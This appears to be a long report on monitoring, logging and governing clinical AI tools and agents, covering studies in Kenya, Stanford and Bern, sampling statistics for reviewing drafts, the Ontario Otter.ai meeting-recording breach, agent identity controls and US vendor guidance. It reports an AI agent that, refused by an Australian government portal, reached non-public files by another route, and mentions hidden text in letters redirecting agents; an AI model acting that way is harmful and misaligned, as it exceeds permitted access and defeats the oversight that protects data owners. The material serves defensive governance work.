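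The trial cannot show what happened to the patients described in the 67 harmful notes, because it took place a year later with a newer version of the tool. It could also miss benefits that take more than 14 days to appear. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect. If she had missed it, the child might not have become visibly worse within that time.

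### Why each link needs its own measure

The Kenyan studies measured four links between the model's advice and the patient's health:

| Link | Measure | Result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Visits with harmful advice | 115 of 1,469 (7.8%) | Whether clinicians followed it |
| Uptake | Harmful advice in the final notes | 67 of 115 (58%) | Whether patients got worse |
| Correction | Existing risks removed or reduced | 118 of 547 (22%) | Whether patients got better |
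| Outcome | Treatment failure with and without the tool | 2.2% and 2.0% | Which advice helped or harmed |

A change in a model's advice may not show in clinicians' notes or in patient outcomes. If a new model gave half as much harmful advice but clinicians followed it twice as often, the number of harmful notes would stay the same. Outcomes alone are a poor way to detect harmful advice because most patients recover whatever the notes contain. Suppose harmful advice reaches the notes in 4.6% of visits, as in Kenya, and causes treatment to fail for one in 100 of those patients. The failure rate would rise from 2% to about 2.05%, and a trial would need roughly 1.5 million patients in each group to detect that reliably.

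Different measures of the output also flag different responses. The Kenyan reviewers judged 1,455 of the 1,469 responses to be fully or mostly in line with local guidelines, including at least 101 of the 115 harmful ones. They found hallucinations in only 50 visits, so at least 65 harmful responses contained none. A hospital that tracked only one of these two measures would have missed most of the harmful responses.

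Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that each link have a responsible person, a review schedule and a limit that triggers action. For example, clinical leaders might track how often staff override the tool, while the safety office investigates serious injuries immediately. Sebin and Karaman Sebin do not propose universal limits, because an acceptable error rate depends on the task and on the staff available to catch errors.

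### Stanford's three kinds of check

Stanford Medicine published its approach in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025). *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) shows how Stanford applies that approach to ChatEHR, which gives language models access to a patient's whole record. Staff monitor the system's integrity (whether it runs without errors), performance (whether its answers are accurate) and impact (whether it brings the intended benefit).

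ChatEHR has seven automations that each do one fixed task, such as checking whether a patient is eligible for transfer. Clinicians prepare test records with agreed answers for each automation, and staff rerun the test whenever a vendor updates or withdraws the model. Staff also extract some of the test patients' data from the EHR again and compare them with the original copy. A difference can reveal a broken data connection that would otherwise be mistaken for a decline in the model's performance. To measure impact, staff track results such as the share of flagged patients who received the recommended referral.

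Users can also ask ChatEHR anything in a chat window, and no test set can cover every question. Staff therefore sort the logged questions by type and check summaries, the most common type, in a 10% sample of sessions. They split each summary into single statements and compare each one with the patient's record. The average summary contained 0.73 statements with no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it.

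These averages give a wrong date the same weight as a wrong drug. The method also cannot detect omissions, the main complaint in Brussels, because it checks only the statements in a summary. To find omissions, a hospital can list the facts that each test summary must contain.

### What to record about each use

These checks depend on knowing what the model received, what it returned and what happened next. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose MedLog, a common format for this information modelled on the standard event log of ordinary computers. Each call to a model produces one record with nine fields. An invented record from the heart clinic might look like this:

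| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time, system, event number | 10:32:07, task 902 |
| Model | Name and version | Referral model, March version |
| User | Person or program that made the call | Referral software, started by a clerk |
| Target | Person or thing the output concerns | Mr C |
| Inputs | Instructions and data | Letter 6040, current medicines |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Retrieved documents, reasoning, confidence | Prescribing guideline |
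| Outputs | What the clinician or patient sees | Draft order for 5 mg |
| Outcomes | Later actions and results | Cardiologist signed for 0.5 mg |
| Feedback | Users' ratings or comments | "Missed the decimal point" |

A security log would contain most of the first seven fields, but the last two are needed to show that the draft was wrong. The software creates the first part of the record when the call begins, so that even a failed call leaves a trace, and adds the outcome when it is known. Shared numbers link the many calls an agent makes for one task.

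Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four deployments in the US, Switzerland and Vietnam. In an intensive care unit in Bern, records from 212 patients showed that 16.5% of a warning system's alarms came within an hour of admission, when doctors were already paying close attention. The unit stopped sending doctors these early alarms. The records also showed that the system's risk estimate fell as a patient's last laboratory test became older, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff could not see this fault at the bedside. In the pilot on appointments, the records showed that predictions of attendance became less accurate in severe weather.

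Three of the four pilots concerned prediction models, so they provide little evidence about agents, which make more calls and take in more text. Complete records of an agent's work would be large and contain a lot of PHI, so Noori and colleagues suggest keeping short records for every use and complete ones for random samples, risky cases and the period after an update. Outcomes are the hardest field to fill in, because a result may appear weeks later in another provider's records.

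### Noticing that the model has changed

Before the Brussels hospital updates its model, it tests the new version on medical exam questions and its own standard tasks. A group of physicians then uses the new version in real work for a fixed period, and the hospital decides from their feedback whether to release it. The hospital also records which version produced each answer. A clinic that uses a vendor's model over the internet has less control, because the vendor can change the model without notice.

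The clinic can save the version name that the vendor's system returns with each answer. This reveals an announced update or a switch to another model, but not a change made under the same name. Rerunning tests after each announced update, as Stanford does, also misses unannounced changes. The heart clinic's weekly test on old letters is safer because it does not depend on the vendor announcing changes.

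Comparing the results letter by letter makes this test sensitive. Suppose the agent fails six letters this week that it handled correctly last week, and corrects none of its earlier failures. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, all six would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%, so the clinic should investigate. A model can answer the same letter differently from one run to the next, so the clinic should first repeat the test several times on an unchanged model to learn how much the results normally vary.

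A fixed test becomes outdated as drugs and guidelines change. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes software that generates new questions and answers from recent clinical notes. Fifteen physicians checked its output and found 83.7% of the questions clinically relevant and 97.8% consistent with the patient's chart. A clinic could keep one set of cases unchanged for comparison over time and refresh another each year.

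Old letters cannot reveal a change in the letters that now arrive, so clinicians also need to review a sample of current drafts. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for declines in performance. Together, the fixed test and the current sample can suggest a cause:

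| Fixed test | Current sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The model, its instructions or its software changed |
| Same | Worse | The patients, the letters or the way staff use the agent changed |
| Worse | Same | The change affects cases that are now rare, or the sample is too small |
| Same | Same | No change large enough to detect |

### How many outputs to review

Suppose 2% of an agent's drafts are harmful and the clinic wants to notice if this rises to 4%. It reviews a random sample of n drafts before and after the suspected change. The usual approximation for the size of each sample is:

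n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed (5% significance), and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise when it is real (80% power). With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04:

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

The number depends heavily on the size of the rise. The table assumes that each review takes five minutes.

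| Rise in harmful drafts | Drafts to review in each period | Review time per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 | 318 hours |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 95 hours |
| 2% to 8% | 200 | 17 hours |

The heart clinic receives 1,000 letters a month, so it would have to review every draft for about five weeks to detect a doubling in the rate of harmful drafts. By then the agent would have produced about 23 more harmful drafts than at the old rate. Samples this small are suited to detecting slow drift and large faults. The weekly fixed test detects changes to the model itself faster.

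The formula assumes that the drafts are independent. Drafts for the same referring doctor may share an error, in which case the clinic needs more of them. For a similar reason, Agweyu and colleagues planned their study as if their 1,500 visits held only half as much information as 1,500 independent visits. The same adjustment would double the clinic's sample from 1,140 drafts to 2,280.

A change of reviewers can also look like a change in the agent. If a strict physician joins the team in the second period, the measured rate of harm may rise even if the agent has not changed. The clinic can avoid this by mixing drafts from both periods and hiding their dates. With one comparison a month at 5% significance, an unchanged agent would still set off a false alarm about once every 20 months. A first alarm should therefore lead to a larger review before anyone stops the agent.

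### Grouping tasks by capability

A hospital that uses one model for several tasks can combine the samples from those tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this called capability-based monitoring. It groups tasks by the ability the model needs, such as summarising, extracting facts or translating, and examines the errors in each group together.

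They argue that monitoring methods built for single-task models do not fit general ones. A model that predicts sepsis learns from a defined group of patients with known outcomes. Its accuracy falls as a hospital's patients come to differ from that group, so staff check for that difference. A large language model learns from a huge and largely unknown collection of text, and nobody trained it for one clinical task or population, so staff have no defined group with which to compare the hospital's patients. Its performance can instead vary with the wording of its instructions, the age of its knowledge or the setting in which people use it. Staff also cannot monitor every task separately when one model performs dozens of them.

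In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model for hospital-course summaries, visit notes and discharge instructions. Reviewers find missing information only occasionally in each task, so no single task shows a clear trend. Combining the errors from all three tasks shows that information goes missing when the input exceeds a certain length. Shortening the input then solves the problem in all three.

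According to the sampling formula, combining tasks makes a rise in harmful outputs easier to detect if it affects all of them, but can make it harder to detect if it affects only one. Suppose reviewers check 380 outputs from each of three tasks in each period, and harmful outputs rise from 2% to 4% in all three. A test of one task would have about a 37% chance of detecting the rise, compared with 80% for a test of the combined sample. If the rise affects only one task, the combined rate increases only to about 2.7%. The combined test would then have an 18% chance of detecting it, about half the chance of a test of the affected task alone.

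Hospitals therefore need to look at both the combined and the separate results. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. They expect a language model to behave differently in different populations, so changes in the patient population still matter, even when there is no training data to compare against. They have not tested their method in a hospital.

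### Models as reviewers

A second language model can read far more outputs than clinicians can. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used models as judges. In studies that compared these judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied considerably between tasks. A judge may be biased towards longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, the first of two answers, or text from a related model. Researchers reduce these biases by shuffling the order of the answers, hiding which model wrote each one, controlling their length, and combining several judgements.

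Simple agreement with experts is a poor test of a judge when harmful outputs are rare. If 20 of 1,000 drafts are harmful, a judge that calls every draft safe agrees with a perfect clinician 98% of the time. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and would be zero for this judge. A hospital should also ask for the share of harmful drafts that the judge catches and the share of safe ones that it flags.

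Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful drafts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It flags 6.5% of all drafts when 2% are harmful, and 8% when the harmful share doubles to 4%. Using the judge's flags alone makes the doubling harder to detect, so the hospital would need about 4,700 drafts in each period instead of 1,140.

Kellogg and colleagues recommend having people review the flagged cases. Clinicians would then remove the false alarms, leaving confirmed harm in 1.6% of drafts before the change and 3.2% after it. The judge would have to screen about 1,430 drafts in each period, but clinicians would read only about 93 in the first and 115 in the second, about a tenth of the work of reviewing without a judge.

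This saving depends on the judge catching the same share of harmful drafts in both periods. If a vendor updates the judge and it begins to miss more errors, the agent will appear to improve. A judge built on the same model as the agent may also miss the kinds of errors the agent makes. The hospital can check for both problems by regularly giving the judge drafts with known errors, recording the judge's version, and having clinicians read some of the drafts it passed. The hospital also needs to count unreadable verdicts separately, which the prompt-injection benchmark by Lee and colleagues did not do.

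### The evidence on live monitoring

Few peer-reviewed studies follow medical AI in live use. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to 28 February 2026 for studies of clinical AI after its development, and found only 18 that met their criteria. Some of the studies tested systems that ran without affecting care, examined monitoring methods, or assessed whether hospitals were ready for AI. Direct evidence from live monitoring was scarce and came mostly from high-income countries and from radiology.

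The review did not search preprints or hospitals' own reports, so it could have missed work such as Stanford's. Both Kenyan studies appeared after the search ended and add evidence from outside high-income countries. Even in radiology, most AI systems in use lack robust performance monitoring, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026). Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

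El Arab and colleagues found monitoring more useful when it came with a way to correct problems, as in Bern, where the unit changed its alarms. They caution that their findings are not tested standards. Sebin and Karaman Sebin found limited evidence that governance itself reduces harm to patients.

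## AI agents and note-takers that nobody approved

A hospital can test and monitor only the AI tools it knows about. On 23 September 2024, Otter.ai, a note-taking tool that an Ontario hospital had never approved, joined an online meeting of the hospital's liver specialists. It transcribed their discussion of seven inpatients, then emailed a summary, with access to the full transcript, to the 65 people on the invitation list. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, describes the cause and the response.

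### How the note-taker got in

The tool belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had joined the meeting group with his personal email address, against hospital policy, and the organiser did not remove him when he left. The invitation therefore stayed in his personal calendar for 15 months. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device and gave it access to that calendar. The tool found the link and joined the meeting without notice. In its letter, the regulator calls the recording inadvertent.

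Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* describes the tool as an AI agent that attended after the physician had stopped going. It may not strictly be an LLM agent, because it could join, transcribe and email in a fixed sequence, with no language model choosing the steps. But nobody asked it to attend that day, and an agent with more tools could do more damage in the same way.

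The hospital learned of the recording only because the tool emailed the transcript to everyone, not just to the physician.

### The response and the recommendations

The hospital cancelled the tool's invitation and told the recipients to delete the email. Fifty-three of the 65 recipients confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital, so the list may have included outdated names besides the physician's. The physician confirmed that he had removed hospital material from his own accounts, but did not respond when the hospital told him to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording. The hospital reported the breach to the regulator on 17 December 2024, 12 weeks after the meeting. It wrote the same day to five of the seven patients, as the other two had died.

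The regulator made eight recommendations but issued no orders, and it asked for an update by 27 January 2026. It recommended that the hospital ask Otter.ai directly to delete the recording, and delete the email from the accounts of the 12 people who had left. In future, the hospital's privacy office should contact such companies itself. The hospital should also state more clearly that staff may not use personal devices for work, audit how access ends when people leave, and require hosts of meetings about patients to admit each participant from a virtual lobby. Finally, it should bring its AI governance into line with the regulator's guidance and warn staff about administrative penalties.

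Only some of the measures would have prevented the recording:

| Measure | Proposed by | Likely effect on the September meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Block AI note-takers on the hospital's network | Hospital | None, because the physician had left and used his own device |
| Train staff about AI tools | Hospital | Little, because he no longer took the hospital's training |
| Check participant lists for AI tools | Hospital | Would have stopped the recording if someone had noticed the tool |
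| Admit participants from a lobby | Regulator | Would have stopped it if the host had recognised the tool |
| Remove leavers from invitations | Regulator | Would have prevented it |
| Ask Otter.ai directly to delete the recording | Regulator | Could only have limited later harm |

### Valid access for an outdated reason

Security software usually looks for signs of an intruder, such as repeated wrong passwords, an unfamiliar device or malicious code. The Ontario incident produced none of these. The invitation was genuine, the physician had given the tool access to his calendar, and the link let the tool into the meeting. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* that nobody hacked or forged anything, and that only the reason for the access had expired.

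To detect such a case, the hospital has to compare access with facts that the login does not contain, such as whether the account holder still works there and whether the participant is a person. The heart clinic's check on patient numbers works similarly.

### Agents that use a clinician's account

Otter.ai could read a calendar, record a meeting and send email. An agent logged in as a doctor can do whatever the doctor's account allows, which may include changing records and orders. Brinsa cites a survey of 250 US health care leaders for Imprivata, a company that sells access management. In clinical workflows, 35% of their organisations ran agents under a clinician's delegated identity and 16% used only service accounts, which belong to software. Another 46% used both.

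When an agent uses a clinician's account, the audit log becomes unreliable. If the log records that Dr D opened Mr B's chart at 09:14 and an agent shares her account, she may have opened the chart herself or asked the agent to do it. The agent may also have picked the wrong patient, or hidden text in a letter may have redirected it. An investigator cannot tell which happened, and Dr D cannot prove that she did not open the chart. HIPAA requires a unique identifier for each user to prevent this kind of doubt.

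Sharing an account also weakens automatic alarms. If Dr D opens 30 charts a day, the security team might set an alarm for any day above 60. An agent on the same account that opens another 300 would set off this alarm daily, so the team might raise the limit to 400. An intruder with Dr D's password could then open 70 charts a day unnoticed, compared with 30 before. If the team did detect misuse, it could not disable the shared account without locking Dr D out of the EHR.

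Delegation need not cause these problems if the log records both identities, for example "referral agent, on behalf of Dr D". The Imprivata figures do not show how many organisations do this, so the 35% is not the share with misleading logs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In its January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's, and 31% let agents operate under human identities. The survey covered many kinds of organisation, not just health care.

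Even before AI agents arrived, organizations could not always tell from their logs who had used an account. Imprivata's *Authentication Issues Cost Frontline Organizations Thousands of Working Hours Each Year* (2026) reports a survey of 700 IT and security decision-makers in health care, manufacturing and similar industries. A third had seen frontline workers share credentials, and only 40% were very confident that they could attribute access to the right person. An agent that uses a shared login makes attribution harder still.

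### Identity, owner, expiry date and inventory

An agent with its own account can have narrower rights and tighter alarm limits than a doctor, and staff can switch it off without affecting anyone else. A named owner decides whether the agent is still needed and responds when it misbehaves. An expiry date ends its access unless the owner renews it. An inventory lists every approved agent, so that staff can recognise one that does not belong. An invented entry for the heart clinic might look like this:

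| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Referral agent 1, with no use of personal logins |
| Acts for | The cardiologist named in each task |
| Owner | The clinic's lead cardiologist, with a named deputy |
| Purpose | Read referral letters and draft orders |
| Access | The referred patient's chart, until the task ends |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews it |
| If the owner leaves | Suspend the agent until someone else accepts responsibility |

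An inventory alone would not have stopped the Ontario note-taker, because the physician installed it after he had left and the hospital would never have listed it. The meeting software would also have needed to refuse every participant except current staff and listed tools. A separate identity would have helped the host recognise the tool only if it had joined under a name that showed what it was.

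An expiry date on the physician's membership of the meeting group would have prevented the recording, even though nobody knew about the tool. If memberships had lapsed after 12 months without renewal, his would have ended by June 2024 at the latest, three months before the recording.

Organizations have to enforce the inventory on every route to their data. Brinsa recounts that in June 2026 an Australian government portal repeatedly refused requests from an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines, but the agent reached non-public files by another route. Officials said it did not appear to have taken personal data.

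Registering agents is harder than registering staff. In *The State of Identity Security in the AI Era*, by the security company Semperis, product director Sarah Cecchetti explains that some agents exist for only 30 seconds. Giving each one an entry in the staff directory could make the directory hundreds of times larger. Existing roles may also give agents more rights than they need, because no role matches their job. A hospital could instead register each type of agent once and issue a new credential for each task. Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, similarly suggests in an interview in *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) that an agent should be able to do a task only for a specified time.

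Short-lived credentials also reduce the number of forgotten accounts. Semperis cites a 2023 Microsoft report in which 80% of the identities used by software were effectively abandoned but still had access. According to Sophos' *The State of Identity Security* (2026), only 34% of organisations regularly audit such identities or replace their credentials. Unclear responsibility may be one reason. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 28% of respondents named security as the owner of agents' access, 21% named development or engineering, and 19% named IT.

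### How common unapproved AI is

Surveys give some idea of current practice in health care. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) gives the main results of Imprivata's survey. Semperis asked about registering AI identities and recovering from exposed credentials, and Wolters Kluwer (2026) asked people who work in health care about their own experience. Companies that sell related products paid for all of these surveys and for the one by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit.

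| Survey | Who answered | Main result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprivata | 250 US health care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy | 72% reported AI tools or agents deployed without formal IT approval "at least occasionally" | Access management, including for agents |
| Semperis | 1,100 organisations in eight countries, all industries | In health care, 66% registered AI identities and 27% were very confident of recovery | Protection and recovery of identity systems |
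| Cloud Security Alliance | 228 IT and security professionals, all industries | 68% could not clearly tell agents from people | Access management for agents (Aembit) |
| Wolters Kluwer | Clinicians and administrators | 40% had encountered unauthorised AI tools and nearly 20% had used them | Clinical decision support |

Imprivata's 72% is a share of organisations, not of AI tools, so an organisation that occasionally finds one unapproved chatbot counts the same as one with dozens of unapproved agents. Bettelheim's report leaves out the words "at least occasionally", which makes the practice sound more regular than the survey showed. If the 250 leaders were a random sample, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because, as Brinsa notes, the methodology page omits the full questionnaire, the recruitment method and the number of people who declined.

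The survey's sponsor, Imprivata, has a clear interest in the result. On 10 March, six months before it published the survey, it launched a product that gives agents their own managed identities and monitors what they do (Imprivata, 2026). Both measures are sensible regardless of who sells them.

The same survey found that 86% of leaders were confident that they could fully control and govern agents' actions. If 72% reported unapproved tools and 86% were confident, at least 58% must have given both answers. A leader could consistently give both if they felt in control of approved agents and knew that others existed, but they could not control agents they had not found. Only 17% thought that existing identity management methods would be enough without changes.

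Organisations with a chief AI officer reported unapproved AI tools more often than those with a chief information officer, at 73% compared with 54%, according to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval*. Brinsa adds a figure of 44% for organisations where a chief information security officer was in charge. Imprivata suggests that a dedicated AI leader may find more of the tools already in use. The overall figure of 72% implies that the two lower groups were small or that organisations with other arrangements reported still higher rates.

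In Semperis' survey, another 31% of health care respondents registered AI identities only partially. Nearly half kept them separate from human identities. Respondents can answer the registration question only for agents they know about, so a "yes" is compatible with Imprivata's finding. The recovery question asked whether respondents were "very confident" that they could "fully regain control" if an agent exposed administrator credentials to an attacker. The 73% who did not report being very confident may include people who were fairly confident.

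An attacker with administrator credentials can create accounts, change permissions and lock staff out. This risk is realistic in hospitals. TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap* reports that 29% of the health care respondents already used agents for security-related help-desk requests, such as password resets, and 60% planned to within a year. Semperis does not give the number of health care respondents. If its ten industries were equally represented, there would be 110, and the 27% would have a margin of error of about eight points.

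The surveys agree, but their sponsors all have a commercial interest in the findings. Wolters Kluwer's survey adds the most to Imprivata's because it asked people about their own behaviour instead of asking leaders about their organisations, though respondents may have understated their use of unapproved tools. The Ontario regulator has no product to sell, but its letter documents only one case. A hospital can get a better figure for itself by listing the applications that have access to staff email and calendars, checking who joined recent online meetings, and comparing both with its approved tools.

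### Bans and approved alternatives

The strongest reason for a ban is that a hospital may be unable to get information back. In Ontario, when the regulator sent its letter 13 months after the meeting, the hospital still had no confirmation that Otter.ai had deleted the recording. The hospital also warns in its new policy that vendors may use patient information to train their own systems. A ban gives staff a clear rule, and the hospital can enforce part of it without judging each product. Its firewall blocks Otter.ai and DeepSeek for everyone on-site.

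However, a firewall cannot cover a personal phone on a mobile network, and someone has to keep adding new products to its blocklist. Bans also don't remove the reasons staff use the tools. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026) reports that staff use unapproved tools to work faster, and one of the company's executives adds that they may take risks when no approved tool is available. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, on the same survey, reports that curiosity was a more common motive among clinicians than administrators. Only 9% of clinicians helped to develop AI policy, compared with 30% of administrators, so the rules may not reflect clinicians' needs.

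Experience with passwords suggests that people evade inconvenient controls. In Imprivata's survey of frontline workplaces, 95% of organisations had seen workers get around login difficulties, for example by staying logged in or sharing credentials. Harsh penalties could also make people hide mistakes. In its training, the Ontario hospital warns of personal fines of up to 200,000 Canadian dollars, which might deter careless use but could also discourage a doctor from reporting a note-taker that had joined a meeting by accident.

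Approved alternatives give staff a legitimate way to save time. Ontario's regulator published guidance on AI scribes in January 2026. According to Mondaq, it also directs providers to the Ontario AI Scribe Program, which the health ministry and the agency Ontario Health set up. Such a programme spares each clinic from assessing every product itself. IAPP's *Ontario's IPC covers potential risks, guardrails as AI meets health care* cites a survey in which about a third of physicians wanted help finding and vetting AI products. Wolters Kluwer also recommends approved tools, but it would profit from selling them.

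An approved tool still needs testing and monitoring, and having one does not eliminate unapproved tools. It also would not have prevented the Ontario recording, because the physician no longer worked at the hospital and apparently did not intend to record anything. Only removing him from the list or controlling entry to the meeting would have prevented it.

The two approaches therefore work best together. A hospital can ban unapproved tools from handling patient information, enforce the ban where people and software enter its systems, and offer an approved tool for the most common tasks. It also needs to decide quickly on new requests, because a doctor who waits six months for an answer may stop asking. To learn about tools already in use, it could let staff report them without punishment for a limited period.

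The hospital can then count the unapproved tools it finds and the requests for new tools. If it finds fewer unapproved tools while requests continue, staff are probably using the approved route. If both numbers fall, staff may have lost interest in AI or started using it on their own phones instead.

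## The US health sector's voluntary security guides

Before a hospital buys an agent, it must decide what evidence to demand from the vendor and what to write into the contract. The most detailed US advice comes from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of private health organisations that advises the government on threats to the sector. The Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) covers the process from the first idea of buying an AI product to the product's retirement. The Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) covers the security of all of a hospital's AI, with a chapter on agents.

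### Who wrote the guides and what has appeared

Eighteen people wrote the third-party guide and ten wrote the governance guide. Most worked for hospitals, insurers, device makers and technology companies. Ed Gaudet of Censinet and Samantha Jacques of McLaren Health, a hospital group, led both guides, and Bill Reid of Google joined them in leading the governance guide. Censinet sells software for assessing vendors and Google sells AI, so both companies could profit from the advice. Providers of direct patient care made up 46% of the Council's cybersecurity working group, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *HSCC Cyber Working Group 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

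Both guides address health care organisations of every size. The third-party guide leaves out AI that a hospital builds itself, such as the Brussels assistant. The federal health IT office, ONC, belongs to the working group and announced the governance guide to providers, as ASRS's *ONC Announces New AI-Cybersecurity Governance Framework for Healthcare* reports. An adviser to the American Hospital Association (AHA) called the governance guide a "must-read". The Council uses the word "must" for the guide's baseline controls, but says that using the guide is voluntary and that following it does not guarantee compliance with the law.

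The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025) promised documents from five groups by the end of March 2026. Of those published, only a one-page list of terms met that deadline.

| Promised in November 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Definitions and education | List of ten terms in November 2025, glossary on 15 April 2026 |
| Third-party risk | Guide on 15 April 2026 |
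| Governance | Guide dated May 2026, released on 1 June |
| Three playbooks on incidents, threat intelligence and security operations | One operations and defence playbook, due in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Secure design of medical devices | No date in the Council's spring list of forthcoming documents |

The spring list comes from the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *HSCC Cyber Working Group Q1 2026 Progress Report* (2026). In June, the council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026) named only the third-party guide and the glossary as companion documents, not the playbook, though the governance guide contains a short template for an incident playbook. TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance confronts AI cyber risk, champions governance* reported that more guidance would follow in the coming months.

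### First questions about an authorisation agent

US health insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they pay for it. Suppose a 150-bed hospital sends 40 authorisation requests a day and wants an agent to handle them. The agent would read the patient's chart, find the insurer's criteria, collect the supporting documents and submit the request.

The Council wants the hospital to ask first whether it needs AI for this. A fixed program that copies diagnoses and test results into the insurer's form might be enough for simple requests, and hidden text in a fax could not redirect it. If the hospital still prefers an agent, it should record how long staff now take per request and how many requests insurers return as incomplete, so that it can tell later whether the agent helped.

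The hospital then rates the risk. The Council describes five levels of autonomy, from software that only assists people to software that works without oversight. It places an agent that submits authorisation requests by itself at Level 3 or higher, even if a person reviews them later, because the insurer has already received them. Autonomy is one of five items that the hospital scores from 0 to 3. Two reasonable people could score this agent differently:

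| Item | Lower reading | Higher reading |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on patient safety | 1 (indirect) | 2 (a bad request delays treatment) |
| Influence on clinical decisions | 1 | 1 |
| Autonomy (Level 3) | 2 | 2 |
| Sensitivity of the data | 2 (PHI) | 3 (PHI at scale) |
| Risk of bias | 1 | 2 |
| Total out of 15 | 7, medium risk | 10, high risk |

The score determines how much testing the agent gets, so the hospital should have two people score it independently. The Council warns that an agent's ability to act and its freedom to decide are separate dangers, but none of the five items covers the agent's tools or the outsiders who can send it text. This agent reads faxes from other providers and sends records out of the hospital, which is good reason to choose the high tier.

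### Evidence from the vendor

For a high-risk product, the Council recommends an AI bill of materials, which is a list of the models, software, data sources and outside companies that the product depends on. It also recommends red teaming before use, after major model updates and at least once a year. Applied to the authorisation agent, its main questions call for this evidence:

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
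|---|---|
| Who processes the data? | Names of the model, its version, the host and every subcontractor |
| Can a document redirect the agent? | A red-team report with the tested version, the attacks that worked and the repairs |
| What can the agent do? | A list of its tools and permissions, demonstrated on a test account |
| Are its requests accurate? | Results on similar patients and insurers, with known weaknesses |
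| Can staff stop it? | A demonstration of the off switch and the return to an earlier version |
| How does it behave elsewhere? | Conversations with other hospitals, and a history of incidents |

The hospital should also ask these questions about products it already uses. The Council notes that vendors have switched on AI features in record systems and medical devices through ordinary updates, without a new review. An existing authorisation program could become an agent in the same way.

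### Contract terms and the duties that follow

The vendor will handle PHI for the hospital, so HIPAA treats it as a business associate and requires a business associate agreement, a contract that limits how it may use the information. The Council considers standard agreements insufficient for AI and offers sample clauses. Each gives the hospital something to do as well as a right:

| Subject | Sample term | What the hospital then has to do |
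|---|---|---|
| Model changes | Release notes 30 days before planned updates; the hospital may delay or reject them | Test each update on a fixed set of requests |
| Subcontractors | The same privacy duties for every company that handles PHI, including the model provider | Compare the current list with the approved one |
| Incidents | Notice within 2 hours if critical, otherwise within 24 | Name someone who can receive the notice at night and stop the agent |
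| Audit | Inspection on 30 days' notice; faults corrected within 30 days | Plan the audit and check the corrections |
| Use of data | No training on the hospital's data without written consent | Check settings and data flows during audits |
| End of contract | Data returned within 30 days, then destroyed | Test the export before it is needed |

The Council's two guides set different deadlines for reporting a breach, so the hospital cannot simply copy their clauses. The third-party guide gives 2 or 24 hours in its sample contract and two days in its sample privacy terms, while the governance guide allows up to 72 hours. A sensible contract would require a telephone warning within two hours, so that staff can stop the agent, and a written report within two days.

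The notice terms for model changes have a more serious gap. The 30 days' advance notice covers planned updates, but a sample clause in the Council's governance guide requires the vendor to report a change in its AI supply chain, such as a new model provider, only "within 30 days". The vendor could therefore replace the model and tell the hospital a month later, after the agent had prepared about 840 requests with a model the hospital had never tested. The hospital should require advance notice of any model change, and immediate notice when an outage or a government order makes advance notice impossible.

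The audit clause also needs an exception. Thirty days is reasonable for a routine inspection, but after a suspected attack the hospital needs the agent's logs the same day. The hospital also needs evidence that the vendor is following the ban on training, because the agent's answers don't show whether the vendor has kept a copy of the hospital's records. The hospital can at least ask to see the retention settings and the vendor's agreement with the model provider.

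### Testing before use

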